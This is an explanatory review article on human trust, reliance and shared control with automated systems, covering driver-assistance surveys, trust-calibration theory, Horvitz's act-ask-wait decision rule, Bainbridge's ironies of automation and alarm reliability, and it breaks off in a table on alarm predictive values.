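# Trust and mistrust of autonomous systems: how poorly fitted human-AI interaction affects performance

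## What trust, reliance and shared control mean

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that carry out part of a task by themselves. These machines include aircraft autopilots, hospital alarms, rescue robots, driver aids in cars and AI agents, which are programs that take a goal from a user and work through the steps on a computer. Researchers in the field, many of them psychologists and engineers, study how to divide a task between person and machine, when a person should leave a decision to the machine, and what happens when the task is divided badly. Many of their explanations rely on the concept of trust, a word researchers have used in several senses.

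### Relying too little and too much

A car that helps with the steering is an everyday example. Its camera tracks the lane markings, and when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, the system beeps, shakes the seat or the wheel, or steers gently back. Many newer cars add partial automation for highways, which combines lane centring, which steers continuously, with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead. These systems work badly in many common situations, so the driver has to keep watching the road, ready to take over.

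Some drivers rely on the technology too little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the settings of nearly 2,400 cars brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C. for service. Lane systems were on in 87% of them, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier, when many drivers found the alerts annoying and switched them off (IIHS, *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 2024). These systems could address as many as 23% of fatal crashes, so drivers who switched them off were probably giving up some protection. It is hard to say how much, because lane systems have so far reduced insurance claims and police-reported crashes less than automatic braking has.

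Other drivers rely on it too much. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems, none of which can replace a driver. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. A crash in July 2026 may be an example of this overreliance. Kyle Shanahan, coach of the San Francisco 49ers, was driving through Palo Alto at 20 mph with Autopilot on when a phone slid off his lap. By his own account, as reported by InsideEVs, he looked down for it, and within seconds the car had veered into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. People also look down for phones in ordinary cars, so the crash doesn't show whether Autopilot made him more willing to do it.

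*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, defines four terms. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, where people rely on a machine that is not good enough for the task, and it can lead them to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, where people reject a machine that is good enough, and the paper lists false alarms as a common cause. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so a driver's mistake may stem from a design decision made years earlier.

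Whether an act counts as misuse or disuse depends on the machine. Cadillac's Super Cruise permits hands-off driving for long stretches, but Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, in the version IIHS studied, does not, so driving that way is misuse only in the Nissan. An owner who switches off a warning that is nearly always a false alarm may have judged it correctly.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, does not need to trust it.

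Management researchers already had a standard definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Other researchers treated trust as a behaviour, the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See related these definitions using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance, meaning acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, is a behaviour.

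The distinction between trust and reliance matters because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. The effort of setting it up may outweigh the benefit. A heavy workload can push people to hand tasks to a machine they doubt, and a driver confident in their own skill may steer by hand even though they think well of the lane centring. A researcher who infers trust from reliance will mistake these effects for changes in trust.

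In the IIHS study of lane systems, systems that drivers had to switch off through a settings menu were more likely to be on than systems with a button. The menu probably makes switching off a nuisance, so reliance goes up without any change in trust. The survey of partial automation, by contrast, recorded an attitude, which doesn't establish reliance. Some of the people who said they felt comfortable treating a car as self-driving may still watch the road.

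According to Lee and See, trust grows from what people learn about a machine's performance, workings and purpose. To show whether that trust is appropriate, they plot it against the machine's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. By this definition, low trust in a poor machine is good calibration rather than distrust.

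Besides being poorly calibrated, trust can have poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It can also have low specificity, which means that a person applies one opinion of the whole system to every function and situation. A driver with highly specific trust would leave the steering to the car on a clear motorway and take it back at roadworks, and might trust the cruise control more than the lane centring on the same trip.

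### Levels of autonomy

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The definition applies to one function at a time, so a machine can take over a little of a job or nearly all of it. The level of autonomy is how much of the task the machine decides and carries out by itself.

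The range from manual control to full autonomy is clearest in robots. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) describes a four-mode control system for robots in hazardous places. In teleoperation, or remote control, the operator commands every movement. In safe mode the operator still drives, but the robot avoids obstacles. In shared control the robot does more of the navigation and the operator steps in from time to time. In full autonomy the robot carries out the task without the operator steering it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a finer scale in 1978, with ten steps. Near the bottom, the computer only suggests options. In the middle, it acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person.

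A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A lane departure warning automates the first two and leaves the rest to the driver, whereas lane centring automates all four for steering. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with the researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators actually behave, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in real plants.

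### Who may take control

A level of autonomy does not specify how control passes between person and machine during a task. In *traded* control, they take turns doing the task. In *shared* control, both act at once, for instance when driver and car both turn the steering wheel. Researchers still disagree about which is better for driving, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present the question as a debate in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

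Mixed initiative means that either the person or the machine may start actions or take control. Jiang and Arkin trace the term to a 1970 paper by Jaime Carbonell about a tutoring program that held a dialogue with its students. Either side could ask questions, whereas in earlier teaching software only the program did. In 1999 James Allen described mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each agent contributes what it does best and the agents negotiate their roles as they work. The same year, Eric Horvitz stressed efficiently interleaving contributions from users and automated services.

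Jiang and Arkin thought these definitions too vague for robots, because they leave "initiative" undefined and do not require that both sides be able to take it. They define initiative as any element of a mission that someone can control, from the motion of the wheels to the choice of goals, and consider it mixed only when each team member has the authority to intervene and seize it. Many systems called mixed-initiative do not meet this definition. In one search-and-rescue system, the robot looked for victims while the operator drove, and neither could take over the other's job. In a planner for the Mars rovers, the user started every planning operation. Lane departure prevention meets the definition in a limited way, because the car can steer without being asked and the driver can steer back.

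They then classify systems by three questions. The first is *what* parts of a mission both the human and the robot can take control of. A mission has three phases: goal setting, planning and execution. If *H* is the set of phases the human may control and *R* is the robot's set, the span of mixed initiative is the number of phases in *H* ∩ *R*. A span of 0 is called disjoint, 1 slightly joint, 2 mostly joint and 3 significantly joint. The lane system has a span of 1 because it shares only execution.

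Shared-control systems differ in how they determine when the robot takes over. A reactive system responds directly to a sensor reading, which is fast. A deliberative system uses a model of the task, the surroundings and the operator's state to weigh the costs and benefits of stepping in. A hybrid system does both.

A person and an autonomous system can coordinate transfers of control explicitly, with a warning or a request before the takeover. They can also coordinate implicitly, by anticipating each other's actions, but that works only if they share an accurate picture of the situation. An adaptive team switches between these methods, and some systems have no coordination at all.

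Most of the mixed-initiative systems that Jiang and Arkin surveyed shared control of just one element, usually the robot's motion, and most made no provision for handing over control. They warn that taking control from a person without proper coordination can lead to distrust. This is plausible, but they reviewed designs and did not measure trust.

### Four kinds of poor fit

Poor fit is a mismatch between the way person and machine interact and the task, the machine's reliability or the person's capacity.

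An alarm can have the wrong threshold. Lane alerts may go off fairly often in regular driving with no imminent danger, an IIHS scientist explained in the institute's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If one moment in a thousand is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of dangerous moments but also sounds in 1% of safe ones, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, for years gave cars points for having driver aids, as Baut (2026) points out in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?*. It now wants to penalise cars whose driver aids beep too much, starting in 2029.

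Control can go to whichever of the person and the robot is less able to make a decision. Some robots block any movement towards an obstacle that their sensors detect. If the obstacle is only a hanging plastic sheet and the operator can see this on camera, the operator would make a better decision about whether to move forward, but the robot still blocks the movement.

If an alert starts only when the car has reached a bend, the driver has to work out what is wrong and steer at the same time. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* calls for an alert to begin when the system detects that the driver's eyes are off the road or that their hands are not ready to steer.

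A poor display can leave a driver unaware of what the system is doing. Tesla's and General Motors' lane centring stopped when the driver steered, and in the Tesla the driver then had to switch it on again. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of four makes for *Design intent gets lost in translation*, and most owners of every make thought their system kept helping when they steered. A driver who believed this could nudge the wheel and then relax with nothing steering the car. The survey did not test the dashboards, so poor displays are only one possible reason for the mistake.

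### Two claims and the evidence for them

People often combine the claim that poorly fitted human-AI interaction lowers performance with the claim that it causes distrust. Lower performance here means that the person and machine together make more errors, work more slowly or have more accidents than they would under a better arrangement.

How much drivers trust a system may not show how well they drive with it. A driver who overtrusts a car may drive worse and still be delighted with it, and one who has stopped believing a useless beep may drive no worse than before. Mueller's survey suggests that design can also affect behaviour without changing what people believe about the system. In the scenarios with a truck and trailer in the next lane, owners whose systems kept working while they steered were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would leave their hands off the wheel than owners whose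 systems did not, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). This held regardless of how they thought their system worked. But the survey measured stated intentions, and the owners had chosen their own cars.

To test the performance claim, researchers need to compare results under different arrangements. For the distrust claim, they need to measure trust itself, usually with a questionnaire, rather than only count how many people switch a system off. They also need to know something about what the machine can do, since a fall in trust after a run of false alarms may be an accurate correction.

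Experiments give the best evidence about cause, because the researcher decides who gets the badly set alarm, but the tasks are often short and participants rarely have much at stake. Meta-analyses pool many experiments and have the same limits. Accident investigations reconstruct real failures in detail but don't count the times the same arrangement worked. Studies of systems in everyday use record what people actually do, but the effects of design, habit and the kind of person who buys the product are hard to separate.

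Surveys measure attitudes directly, but their results depend on who is asked and what people say about themselves. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. The survey, paid for by a brake maker, collected professional opinions rather than crash counts. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) describes a British survey of 1,350 motorists for a car dealership group, in which 21.3% said they disable automatic emergency braking. IIHS inspected cars around Washington instead of asking drivers, and found front crash prevention on in 96% of them. The countries and cars differ, however, and in many current designs the driver cannot turn the system off.

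## Theory: when a person should rely on a machine and when a machine should act

Some theories of human-automation interaction explain when a person leaves a task to a machine. Others cover when a machine should act on its own, or how a person's skill and attention change once the machine has taken over most of the work. The theories differ on which designs will fail and why.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

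In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir took a theory of trust between people and applied it to machines. The theory came from a 1985 study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. In their account, trust starts with predictability, because people trust a partner whose behaviour they can anticipate. It later rests on dependability, meaning that the partner behaves consistently, and eventually on faith, a general judgement that they can rely on the partner. Muir expected an operator's trust in a machine to develop in the same order.

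Muir and Neville Moray tested this in two experiments with a simulated process plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But the stages seemed to come in reverse, with faith mattering early on. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had much chance to see it work, so at first they could judge it only by its purpose. On this view, trust develops in no fixed order and depends on what information people have.

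In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, probably because operators can learn to correct for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% too little, the operator can set it about 11% higher.

Whether people rely on a machine depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine, because the alternative is usually to do the job themselves. John Lee and Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could run equipment such as pumps by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In their experiments, published in 1994, operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended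 to choose the automatic controller. If *T* is trust and *S* is self-confidence, the simplest version of the theory is that people hand over control when *T* > *S*.

This would be a sensible rule if people judged both the machine and themselves accurately, because the better of the two would then do the job. But an error in either judgement can lead to disuse. Suppose a controller gets 90% of batches right and the operator gets 80%. An operator who puts the controller at 90% and their own skill at 95% will run the plant by hand and do worse, despite having perfectly calibrated trust in the controller. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found a bias of this kind in 1993. Their participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

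Self-confidence also affects how people react to errors. When a car navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it, and used it less, than drivers in an unfamiliar city, who had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

Lee and Moray fitted a statistical model to the operators' ratings and choices over time. According to Lee and See, it accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much the operators used the automation. Trust and self-confidence explain only part of this close fit, because the model also included each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control. The choices could also have influenced the ratings, since an operator who has just switched to manual control may justify the switch by reporting less trust.

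Trust lagged behind the machine's performance. It went on falling for some time after a fault appeared, and it recovered gradually after the fault had gone. A first-order differential equation describes this pattern:

*dT/dt* = (*T\** − *T*)/*τ*

Here *T\** is the level at which trust would settle given the machine's current performance, and *τ* is a time constant. The solution is an exponential curve, *T*(*t*) = *T\** + (*T*₀ − *T\**)e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *T*₀ is trust at the moment of the fault. Suppose trust starts at 80 out of 100, a permanent fault justifies a level of only 40, and *τ* is three trials. Trust falls to about 55 after three trials and 45 after six, and throughout, the operator trusts the machine more than its performance justifies.

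### How disuse sustains itself

In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance form a loop. It starts when an operator learns about a controller by watching it, from its display, from training and from colleagues' gossip. The operator then forms beliefs about the controller's performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the controller does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithm suits the present situation. *Purpose* is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that.

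These beliefs turn into trust partly through reasoning about the evidence and partly through rules of thumb, such as trusting anything of a familiar type. Lee and See think feelings have the most influence. The operator then engages the controller or works by hand, depending on trust and other influences such as workload and self-confidence. If the operator engages the controller, how well it performs depends on conditions such as how well engineers have maintained it. The display shows some of what happened, which gives the operator new information.

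Trust that rests on only one of the three bases tends to be fragile. Someone who knows only that a controller has worked so far cannot interpret its first failure. If they also understand the algorithm, they may see that an unusual input caused the failure and keep trusting the controller in ordinary conditions.

Calibration, resolution and specificity describe how well the resulting trust fits the machine. If three controllers succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, an operator who expects exactly those rates is well calibrated. An operator who expects 65%, 70% and 75% is right on average but has poor resolution, and will probably use the worst controller too much and the best too little. Operators in the process-control studies showed high specificity between functions, because a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trust also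 has temporal specificity, which is high when trust follows a machine's changes from moment to moment and low when it reflects only the machine's long-term record. The time constant *τ* measures this, and someone with a large *τ* will have out-of-date trust whenever conditions change quickly.

The loop can trap people in disuse. Suppose two operators both rate their own skill at 60 out of 100, and a new controller warrants trust of 80. One starts with trust of 62, switches the controller on, watches it work and ends up near 80. The other starts at 58, works by hand and sees nothing that would change their mind. A four-point difference in initial trust has led to a lasting difference in behaviour. Lee and See think this feedback can push people into fully automatic or fully manual control. It may also be one reason why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 study after the automation's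 reliability improved.

The strength of the trap depends on what the machine does. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen shows its suggestions even when the user ignores them, so someone who doubts it can still track how accurate it is. But a user who switches off a pump controller gets no evidence of how well it works while it is off.

First impressions matter for the same reason. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that people trusted and used automation less if it had started out unreliable, even after it improved. People who expect a machine to be perfect may also give up on it when they find it isn't.

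High trust can sustain itself too. Operators check a highly trusted machine less often, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. A large failure will usually become obvious anyway, but an operator who works by hand may never find out how much the machine could have helped.

The model doesn't give a level of reliability below which people stop using a machine. Studies have placed the start of a steep drop in trust at 60%, 70% and 90% reliability. Lee and See conclude that this threshold depends on the system, when failures happen, their consequences and what people expected.

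### When an assistant should act, ask or wait

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a rule for when a machine should start an action itself. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside the Outlook email software. LookOut analysed each message the user opened and tried to help with scheduling. If a message proposed lunch on Friday, it could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Because the user might not want an appointment, LookOut estimated the probability that they did from the message's text, using a classifier first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

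Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Each option open to the program has one value if the user wants the action and another if they don't. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

expected value = *p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if not wanted)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that when the user wants an appointment, creating it is worth 10, asking first is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 4, because the user can still create it by hand. When the user doesn't want one, creating it is worth −8, asking is worth −2 and doing nothing is worth 0. Then:

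- Act: 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8
- Ask: 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2
- Do nothing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 4*p*, which means *p* > 1/3. Acting is better than asking when 18*p* − 8 > 10*p* − 2, which means *p* > 3/4. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and act when it is above 3/4. The table gives the expected values at three probabilities.

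| Probability that the user wants the action | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 | −4.4 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 3.6 | 7 | 8.2 | Act |

If the program couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 4/7, or about 57%. Just above that point, it would create unwanted appointments 43% of the time.

The upper threshold depends on how much harm an unwanted action does. If the harm is *c* instead of 8, acting is worth 10*p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is better than asking when *p* > (*c* − 2)/*c*. This threshold is 75% when *c* is 8, as before, 90% when *c* is 20, and 99% when *c* is 200. The lower threshold stays at 1/3, because the choice there is between asking and doing nothing. An assistant that pays bills should therefore ask much more often than one that opens a calendar, even if it is equally good at guessing what the user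 wants.

The harm from a wrong choice also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen is big enough that a new window doesn't cover their work. A user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, so the program should help more readily. The program should ask less often when unwanted questions do more harm. In the example, if the harm from an unwanted question were 5 instead of 2, the program should ask only when *p* was between about 56% and 60%. If the harm were above about 5.3, it should never ask.

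LookOut also waited longer to make an offer when a message was long, because data from several users showed that they generally spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar. When it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves.

The rule picks the best option only if the probability and the values are right. A program that estimates 90% when the true figure is 60% will act too often. If its designers underestimate how much interruptions bother people, it will interrupt too much, and users may switch it off and not see whether it improves. Alarm designers face the same trade-off, and the rarity of real danger makes it harder. Horvitz didn't compare how well people worked with and without LookOut, so the paper argues well for the rule but gives little evidence of its benefits.

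Horvitz's equations also treat each decision separately. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that designers should optimise the whole course of an interaction. For example, the response a user likes best now may make them rely too much on a coding assistant later, while a question they find tiresome may lead to better code. A designer could include such effects in Horvitz's values, but would first have to estimate their size.

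### The work left to the operator

Horvitz's rule and the comparison of trust with self-confidence both leave out how working with a machine changes the person. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble, and designers who want to replace operators they consider unreliable can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator has to do the remaining tasks, watch the machine and take over when it fails.

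Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. After a long time watching an automatic system, an expert may control the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but in an emergency there is no time to do so.

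Watching isn't easy either. In studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective watch on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

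Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. If a valve slowly sticks, a controller may push other settings further and further to keep the output steady, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller can't adjust them any further. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Some of these problems get worse as automation improves. Frequent alarms give operators practice, so the systems that rarely need human help may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, having them practice on a simulator.

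The studies cited in the paper didn't all find manual control better. In one, a system performed worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that such aids are most useful when workload is high.

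These problems can arise without distrust. An operator may have an accurate opinion of a machine that fails once a year and still be too out of practice to take over from it. Remedies other than automation can also make a problem worse. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the human factors profession, including its reliance on training and procedures.

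### Silent machines and neglected teamwork

In several of Bainbridge's examples, the operator can't see what the machine is doing. In a 1990 paper, *The 'Problem' of Automation: Inappropriate Feedback and Interaction, Not 'Over-Automation'*, Donald Norman argued that this was the real fault. Norman called it "silent automation". For example, an autopilot might hold an aircraft level while one engine loses power. A human copilot would probably mention having to steer harder and harder to one side, but a silent autopilot keeps correcting until it no longer can. If Norman is right, the designer should make the autopilot report what it is doing, but needn't take any work away from it.

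The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Better feedback would help an operator notice the sticking valve sooner, but it would help much less if the operator's manual skills had faded.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, extend the argument from feedback to interdependence, where what one team member does affects what another can or should do. In their approach, coactive design, designers work out how person and machine will depend on each other and shape the machine's autonomy around that. If designers neglect this, each increase in autonomy saves the person some effort but makes the machine harder to follow, which the researchers call opacity. Eventually the confusion outweighs the effort saved, and the team performs worse.

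To test this, they had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play a computer game, each with a software agent as a partner. The pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The researchers programmed the agent to carry out its tasks without mistakes, so that overtrust couldn't explain a bad result. Every student played at four levels of autonomy:

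1. The student commanded each step, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several steps, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student gave one command to start, and the agent did everything else by itself, including choosing whether to look for a block or deliver one.

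The agent reported when it had completed a task, but gave no other information about what it had seen or was about to do.

As autonomy rose, the students found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to follow. The average time to finish the game fell at first and then rose, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds between games, whereas a coordination error might add 30 seconds, so this variation could easily have hidden a real effect. The researchers also point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of students, but this is weak support because the figure would have been about 75% even if the four levels had been equally good.

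The errors are better evidence. At the highest level, the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level. The partners also spent more time holding blocks of the same colour, which was mostly wasted effort. Players lost only ten blocks in the experiment, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, which is too few to conclude much from. Of the students, 63% thought the team at the third level had performed best, and 17% chose the fourth.

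The experiment therefore found worse coordination at the highest level of autonomy, but did not establish that the team was slower. It also can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of a lack of communication, because nobody played with a fully autonomous agent that shared its information. Norman's argument implies that such an agent would have done well. The students ranked the third-level agent first as the one they would like to play with again, but the researchers didn't measure trust. The agent carried out its tasks perfectly, so the coordination problems were not due to incompetence on its part.

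### Responsive machines and sufficient trust

Lee and See wrote about machines that mostly did a well-defined job under a person's supervision. In 2023 Erin Chiou and John Lee argued that, with more capable systems, designers should help people work out how far to trust a machine as they interact with it, rather than treat calibrated trust as the goal.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that a machine should have *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate needs and provide useful responses in varied situations. They agree with the older view that designers should give the operator the right information at the right time. In complex work, however, people often have to make hard decisions whatever information they have, and too much of it can tire them into leaving the decision to the machine. Responsivity also differs from speed, since a fast answer is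 poorly responsive if it interrupts the operator at a bad moment.

The researchers accept the criticism that this relational view needs to become testable. They have drafted five criteria for responsivity: the machine's resources for its task, its anticipation of the person's needs, a clear division of work, its grasp of the context, and its priorities. Under the last, a machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, above those of the person working with it when the two conflict. That may suit a military team, but it would change whose costs and benefits go into Horvitz's equations. The researchers have found support for the criteria in earlier studies, and plan to turn the criteria into a rating scale and test it with participants.

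Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for enough trust to do the task. They call this *trust satisficing*, after the term for settling on an option that is good enough. The amount needed depends on the situation. A team needs little trust to let a slow rover map an empty building alone, because little is at stake, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need more trust than it deserves. When trust falls short, the robot can try to raise it, such as by explaining or apologizing. The team can also reduce the trust required by lowering the robot's autonomy, so that a person flies the drone. If people trust the robot too much, it can warn them about its limits.

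Lowering a drone's level of autonomy is compatible with calibrated trust, because people can still work with the drone while trusting it little. Raising their trust keeps it calibrated only if the drone warrants more trust, but a team under pressure to finish a mission may be tempted to raise it anyway.

The proposal also requires measuring trust during a mission, when people have no time for questionnaires. Webb and Hunt suggest signs such as how often people override the robot and how closely their movements match the robot's. In an earlier experiment, 22 participants each worked with two robots, and changes in their trust correlated with how well they moved in step with the robot they used most. But people override robots for many reasons, so overrides are a better measure of reliance than of trust.

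Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe person and machine as linked control loops. Each takes in information, compares the situation with a goal and acts to close the gap, much as a thermostat does. The pair will work badly if either side's information is incomplete or their goals contradict each other. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm may predict from health data what a patient's treatment will require, while only the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need extra help. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a design framework and state that they have not validated it as a predictive theory.

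At a September 2025 workshop organized by Chen and colleagues, 70 researchers named insufficient theory of human-AI interaction most often as a barrier to progress. The field already has many frameworks, so the shortage is probably of falsifiable theories.

### Results that would count against each theory

Muir's fixed order of stages has already fit the data poorly. Lee and See propose instead that trust follows the available information. If so, people who have only read what a machine is for should base their trust on its purpose, and people who have only watched it work should base theirs on its performance. If both groups gave the same grounds for their trust, Lee and See's proposal would be wrong too.

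According to the theory of trust and self-confidence, people will use a machine less if they become more confident in their own skill while their trust in the machine stays the same. Researchers could test this by raising people's self-confidence with practice or favourable scores and checking whether they rely on the machine less.

Researchers could test whether disuse persists because people who avoid a machine get too little evidence of how well it works. They could improve a machine that people have stopped using, then require a randomly chosen half of those people to use it for a while. This half should regain more trust than the half who remain free to avoid the machine. If both halves regained trust equally, lack of evidence couldn't be what sustains disuse.

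Horvitz's arithmetic follows from its assumptions, so it cannot be refuted by experiment, but an experiment could show that an assistant with these thresholds helps people no more than one that always asks. The assistant might estimate probabilities badly, or the harm an interruption does might vary too much to predict.

Bainbridge's account implies that people who have only monitored a task will handle a takeover worse than people who have kept practising it, and that the difference will grow as failures become rarer. If monitors took over just as well, that would count against the account. Norman's argument implies that better feedback will restore performance without any cut in automation. If researchers varied feedback and autonomy separately, and only a cut in autonomy helped, Norman would be wrong. The same experiment would test coactive design if the feedback included the machine's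 plans and what it had detected. Coactive design implies that high autonomy will do harm mainly when the machine doesn't share this information. If high autonomy did just as much harm when the machine shared it, support for teamwork wouldn't solve the problem.

The predictions about takeover, feedback and teamwork concern performance, and all could hold even if people's trust never changed. It is harder to say what would refute the newer proposals. Responsivity should predict how well people cooperate with equally reliable machines, and if it doesn't, it adds little to older measures. Webb and Hunt's approach implies that teams that adjust a robot's autonomy to their trust in it will complete more missions than teams that keep its autonomy fixed. To test that, researchers would have to define sufficient trust before the mission starts, because no result could count against the theory if they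 called trust sufficient whenever a mission succeeded.

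## Laboratory experiments on alarms and monitoring

An alarm monitors a system for faults and leaves a person to decide how to respond. Lowering the alarm's threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Most laboratory experiments on this trade-off measure how people perform with alarms set to different thresholds, and few also measure trust.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

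Compliance means acting when the machine raises an alarm, as when a pilot looks at the fuel gauge as soon as a warning sounds. Reliance on silence, which alarm researchers call "reliance", means not checking for oneself while there is no alarm, as when a pilot never looks at the gauge unless a warning sounds.

Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that the two responses should depend on different facts. Once an alarm is sounding, what matters is how often its alarms are right, and the faults it missed on other days are irrelevant. While it is silent, what matters is how often silence is right, and past false alarms are irrelevant. In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, expressed these as two conditional probabilities:

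- positive predictive value = *P*(fault | alarm)
- negative predictive value = *P*(no fault | silence)

Both depend on how common faults are. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 intervals and has a fault in 20 of them. A low-threshold alarm catches 90% of the faults but also sounds in 10% of the normal intervals. A high-threshold alarm catches 70% and sounds in 1% of the normal intervals.

| | Low-threshold alarm | High-threshold alarm |
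|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 18 | 14 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Alarms that are right | 16% | 59% |
| Silent intervals without a fault | 99.8% | 99.4% |

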